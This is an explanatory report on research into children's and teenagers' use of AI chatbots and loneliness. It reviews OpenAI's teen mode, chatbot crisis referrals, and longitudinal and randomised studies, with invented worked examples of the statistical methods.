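Researchers have paid less attention to tweens than to teens. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a test for ages 7 to 11, but Mock and Brewster studied only adolescents. In the census, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings with AI.

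### Protections for minors

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Since August it has automatically placed those users, and anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, in ChatGPT for Teens. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises stronger safeguards and more controls for parents. The mode also limits how far the chatbot can present itself as human.

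Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Jenny Radesky, an adviser on the census, welcomed the idea of a separate ChatGPT experience for minors. But they had found gaps in the parental controls OpenAI introduced in 2025, and they wanted evidence that the new protections worked (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). The institute's test later gave the teen mode the worst grade, and OpenAI disputes that grade.

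Mock and colleagues based their teen instructions on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, so their results provide a second, less direct check. The instructions reduced failures in all 18 models, which suggests that telling a chatbot it is talking to a teen is worthwhile, but they did not help the models notice indirect suicide risk. OpenAI's actual teen mode has other safeguards and may do better or worse.

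All of this depends on knowing which users are children, and an age estimate based on an account may be wrong when a child uses a parent's account.

### What a referral is worth

In the census, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support. In the test by Brewster and colleagues, general chatbots gave a referral in 73% of emergencies. Most children who talk about their feelings are not in an emergency, so the lower census figure does not show that chatbots perform worse with real children.

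The 39% figure is surprisingly high. If chatbots gave referrals only in emergencies, and in 73% of those, more than half of these children would have had an emergency (39 / 73). That is hard to believe, because the group includes children who asked about a quarrel with a friend. Chatbots probably also offer helplines in many milder conversations, and frequent users have more chances to see a number. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot sometimes showed crisis contacts in low-risk cases and missed more obvious danger. This makes it more likely that many of the children who most needed a referral are not among the 39%.

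A referral does not guarantee that a child gets help. In one study in the review, most of the 29 chatbots tested offered emergency contacts, but the details were often wrong. In another, none of the adults who had used chatbots during a crisis reported using a crisis line, although chatbots had suggested it, and some had found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the text-message helpline Crisis Text Line, want researchers to test whether a chatbot could connect a young person directly to a human counsellor. Some chatbots already let users contact a helpline from inside the chat, but the companies have not published how many young people do.

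## Studies over time and experiments on well-being

The census does not show whether loneliness or heavy AI use comes first. Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people several times or by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot. They have begun to do both, though mostly with adults.

### Asking the same children twice

The simplest study over time has two rounds of questions, known as waves, perhaps six months apart. Researchers measure each child's loneliness and AI use in both waves and then fit two equations:

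L₂ = a + b·L₁ + c·A₁ + error

A₂ = d + f·A₁ + g·L₁ + error

L is loneliness, A is AI use, and the small numbers mark the wave. The quantities of interest are c and g, which can both be above zero. If c is above zero, children who used more AI in the first wave were lonelier in the second than children who started out equally lonely but used less. If g is above zero, lonelier children later used more AI than less lonely children who started with the same amount of use.

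The equations include b·L₁ and f·A₁ because people's loneliness and AI use tend to stay at similar levels. Without b·L₁, AI use could predict later loneliness only because lonely children use more AI and remain lonely.

Here is an invented example. Loneliness runs from 0 to 10, and AI use is the number of days a week on which a child talks to a chatbot as a friend. Suppose the estimates are L₂ = 1 + 0.6·L₁ + 0.1·A₁ and A₂ = 0.5 + 0.7·A₁ + 0.2·L₁. The predictions for three children would be:

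| Invented child | Loneliness, wave 1 | Chatbot days, wave 1 | Loneliness, wave 2 | Chatbot days, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Cleo | 7 | 0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |

Ana and Ben start out equally lonely, and Ben's five chatbot days add half a point to his later loneliness. He still becomes slightly less lonely between the waves. A positive c means that chatbot users end up lonelier than similar children, not necessarily lonelier than they were before. Neither Ana nor Cleo uses a chatbot at first, but Cleo's greater loneliness adds 0.6 of a day to her later use.

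### Hidden causes and usual levels

An omitted cause can produce a positive c even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that children who confide in chatbots and children who don't start out equally lonely, and that depression raises a child's loneliness by one point over six months. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second are depressed, average loneliness rises by 0.6 points in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Unless the researchers had also measured depression, the difference would appear in the equations as an effect of the chatbot.

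This happens with real data too. *Reciprocal effects between loneliness and sleep disturbances from adolescence to mid-adulthood* (the HUNT study) used surveys from 1995, 2006 and 2017. Most of the links over time between loneliness and poor sleep were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for anxiety and depression. The only one that remained was that poor sleep in 2006 predicted loneliness in 2017. But researchers can only adjust for causes they have measured.

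A second problem is that the two equations above mix differences between people with changes within a person. If one teenager always talks to chatbots a lot and is always fairly lonely, and another always talks to them less and is less lonely, comparing the two shows a link between chatbots and loneliness. Yet neither teenager may feel any lonelier in months of heavier use. *Within-person reciprocal associations among physical activity, loneliness, and social anxiety in adolescence* finds the same weakness in most earlier longitudinal research on its own subject.

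The usual remedy is a random-intercept model, which splits each answer into the person's usual level and a departure from it:

loneliness of child i at wave t = average at wave t + usual difference of child i + departure at wave t

Researchers then fit the two equations to the departures alone, to test whether a child who used chatbots more than usual in the spring was lonelier than usual in the autumn. They normally need at least three waves, because two are too few to separate a usual level from a change. In *Smartphone Dependence, Sleep Quality, and Suicidal Ideation Across Adolescence*, a six-year study, teenagers who were generally more dependent on their smartphones also generally had more suicidal thoughts (a correlation of 0.32). This correlation compares different teenagers, so it does not show that a teenager's suicidal thoughts increased after becoming more dependent.

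Even this model can mislead if something changes in a child's life between waves, such as a move to a new school.

### The North Carolina studies

The results most relevant to the census come from Anne Maheux and colleagues at the University of North Carolina. According to KJZZ, Maheux told NPR that middle school students in one state who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. The study was still unpublished when NPR described it in October 2026, so the finding rests on her account, which included no sample size, margin of error or effect size.

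*研究：寻求聊天机器人陪伴的青少年更感孤独*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. The researchers surveyed more than 2,300 middle schoolers, and one in five said they used AI for emotional closeness. Those most eager to make friends with chatbots were more likely to report greater loneliness later. Mitch Prinstein, a co-author, said that two to four children in every classroom would rather interact with chatbots than with other children. In a class of 25, that would be 8% to 16%.

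It is unclear from either account whether the researchers compared children who started out equally lonely, or whether they separated changes within a child from differences between children. The finding would be much stronger if they did both. With a sample of 2,300, even a slight difference in loneliness could be statistically significant.

One girl in the newspaper's article shows how hard it can be to separate the two directions. Madeline, 12, told her mother that she had befriended a chatbot because she was lonely. She spent her entire daily half hour of iPad time talking to it and turned down video calls from her friends, so the chatbot also replaced some of the contact she might have had.

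Maheux suggests a related explanation, that a chatbot may relieve stress or loneliness right away, but relying on it keeps young people from learning to cope with ordinary stress. If so, a child could truthfully report in a survey that the chatbot helped and still be worse off a year later.

Her team also studied young adults and found that mental health worsened over time among those who used AI more for companionship or felt they relied on it too much. Maheux called the results similar, but the outcome she described was mental health in general, and the group included people who felt too reliant on AI for thinking as well as for their emotions.

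### Distress first, or chatbots first?

*AI Technology panic* (2024), by Huang, Lai and colleagues, followed Chinese adolescents and provides the clearest published result on this age group. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. The adolescents' motives for using AI, to escape from their feelings and to find social connection, mediated the link between their earlier mental health and later dependence.

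This does not contradict Maheux, because Huang and colleagues measured dependence on AI rather than companionship, and anxiety and depression rather than loneliness. They submitted their study in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so their participants had had little time to form habits with today's kind of chatbot.

The review concludes that, "across studies", distress precedes AI use more consistently than AI use precedes distress. But its only citation for this is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which is weak grounds for reassurance about children who use chatbots as friends in 2026. The review also calls longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited".

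Among adults, the link between chatbot use and later loneliness depends on how researchers measure loneliness. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report that using chatbots more for social purposes predicted an increase in emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

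Social connection changes slowly and emotional isolation may respond faster, so a year could be enough to affect only isolation. A single question is also a noisier measure. If a person's first answer captures their loneliness badly, adjusting for it does not fully remove the original difference between chatbot users and others. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise caution.

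*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, reports that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people, the displacement that many parents fear. However, the study had only two waves, and its explanation has at least three steps: companionship, human contact and well-being. At least two of these must have been measured in the same wave, so their order remains uncertain.

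### Results that favour chatbots

Some studies have found benefits. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research on severely lonely college students in China. Those who used Replika, a companion chatbot, became less lonely over one, three and five months than students who relied on standard psychological support activities. They also became less socially anxious and more confident in social situations. The comparison group matters because severely lonely people often improve anyway. The result suggests that a companion chatbot can help some very lonely adults, but not that it would help 12-year-olds who have friends.

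*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found two opposing links in three waves of data, also from China. Students who felt more supported by AI were later less lonely. A difference of one standard deviation in felt support (a typical difference between students) predicted a score about 0.9 points lower on a loneliness questionnaire that normally runs from 8 to 32. But students who felt more supported also became more anxious about socialising, which predicted more loneliness. Multiplying the two steps of this second link (0.161 × 0.232) gives an increase in loneliness of only about 0.04 standard deviations.

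The study measured how supported students felt rather than how much they used a chatbot. Someone can spend hours with a chatbot and feel little support, or feel helped by one short conversation.

Dependence on AI is equally hard to interpret. In *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, more dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and in turn had fewer anxiety symptoms. The dependence scale included worries about competition and being replaced, so a high score may partly reflect being busy with AI-assisted coursework. The researchers treat the result as evidence that dependence doesn't simply lead to harm, but not as proof that it protects anyone.

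### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

Researchers in a randomised trial assign people to activities by chance. Each group should therefore include similar numbers of people who are depressed, are shy or have few friends, even if nobody measured those traits. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, the assigned activity is probably the cause.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early trial, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The trial assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, either by text or with one of two kinds of chatbot voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The assigned conditions had no significant effect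 on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

People who used the chatbot more each day, whatever their assigned condition, were lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it beyond what the trial required, so this finding does not come from the randomisation and has the same weakness as the link in the census. Because every condition involved a chatbot, the trial also could not show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

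In a newer trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, first-semester college students spent two weeks sending daily messages to a supportive chatbot or to another new student chosen at random, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers preregistered the trial, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

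Talking to the chatbot therefore helped no more than writing a sentence in a diary, although it also did no visible harm. This trial does not support the claim in the Star's full headline that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". The human partner also had an advantage no chatbot could match, because two new students at the same college might meet and become friends.

Li and colleagues note that short conversations with chatbots had immediate benefits in earlier research. Those benefits can be real without adding up over two weeks, as Maheux's explanation would predict.

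### Two weeks without AI

In the most informative recent trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reported November 2026). The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). During the break, the two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

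If β is in standard deviations, as it usually is, the first effect would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 and −0.29 to −0.03. The effect is probably real but small, and the data do not show that it grew after the break.

Surprisingly, 84.4% of participants had been using AI most often for productivity, and few had been looking for a friend. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Asking a colleague about a spreadsheet can lead to a conversation about other things, which someone who asks ChatGPT instead would miss.

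The participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. The break also covered every use of AI assistants, so the minority who used them for companionship could account for some of the effect.

The trial can be roughly compared with the census. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the census gap between daily users and rare or non-users is about half a standard deviation. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be about a fifth of that gap. This suggests that AI could contribute to the gap without explaining most of it, though the comparison applies a two-week trial of adults to children's habits formed over years.

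### Companionship, homework and therapy

Surveys generally find that why people use AI matters more than how much they use it. A Canadian survey of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12, almost the same ages as in the census, found that one in five had used AI for emotional needs. According to uOttawa, which ran the survey, these students were more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others. In a study of young adults cited in the review, people who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning and exploration were less depressed and anxious. Both studies, like the census, surveyed people only once.

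The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a reason not to assume that practical use is socially harmless. In a survey, people who use AI to learn may report higher well-being because curious, organised people tend to use it that way. Randomisation removes that bias. The harm could be larger or smaller for children than for adults. A child who asks ChatGPT about fractions may lose ten minutes with a parent, but still sees classmates all day whether or not AI is available. Nobody has tested search summaries separately, though reading one seems unlikely to replace much time with other people.

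Therapeutic programmes need separate evidence, because results for a supervised programme do not show whether a companion app is helpful or harmful, or vice versa. According to the review, therapeutic programmes usually operate under tight controls and with clinical oversight, unlike ChatGPT or Character.AI. The review also notes that research on adolescents has concentrated on AI for screening, prediction and treatment rather than on the chatbots they use by themselves.

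### Why children are missing from the trials

None of these trials was designed to study children aged 9 to 17, and no published trial seems to have tested whether using a chatbot changes loneliness at those ages. The college students Li and colleagues studied are the closest in age. Researchers have run experiments with adolescents on other questions. In one described in the review, adolescents took more risks when virtual characters encouraged them to, but such an experiment measures an immediate reaction, not the effects of a friendship that develops over months.

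Ethics is the most obvious obstacle to experiments. Jacobs reports in *AI is the new best friend for many teens* that Common Sense Media recommends nobody under 18 use AI companions until the companions have stronger safeguards. A researcher who assigned a lonely 12-year-old to use one would need to persuade an ethics board, a parent and the child that the risk was acceptable. The chatbots' minimum ages are another obstacle.

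Detecting small effects also requires large samples. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control condition. A trial of that size, with two equal groups and no adjustment for starting loneliness, has a margin of error of about 0.29 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect of the two-week break from AI. Researchers would need about 3,100 children to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Measuring loneliness beforehand and adjusting for it could cut that number by half or more.

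Taking AI away from children would be easier to justify than assigning it, since few parents would object to two weeks without ChatGPT. It would still be difficult, because children would encounter AI in search results and school apps, and those with school laptops could use chatbots without the researchers' tracking software detecting it. A trial could ask families to block only chatbots and AI companions, not search or school software, and then follow the children for several months.
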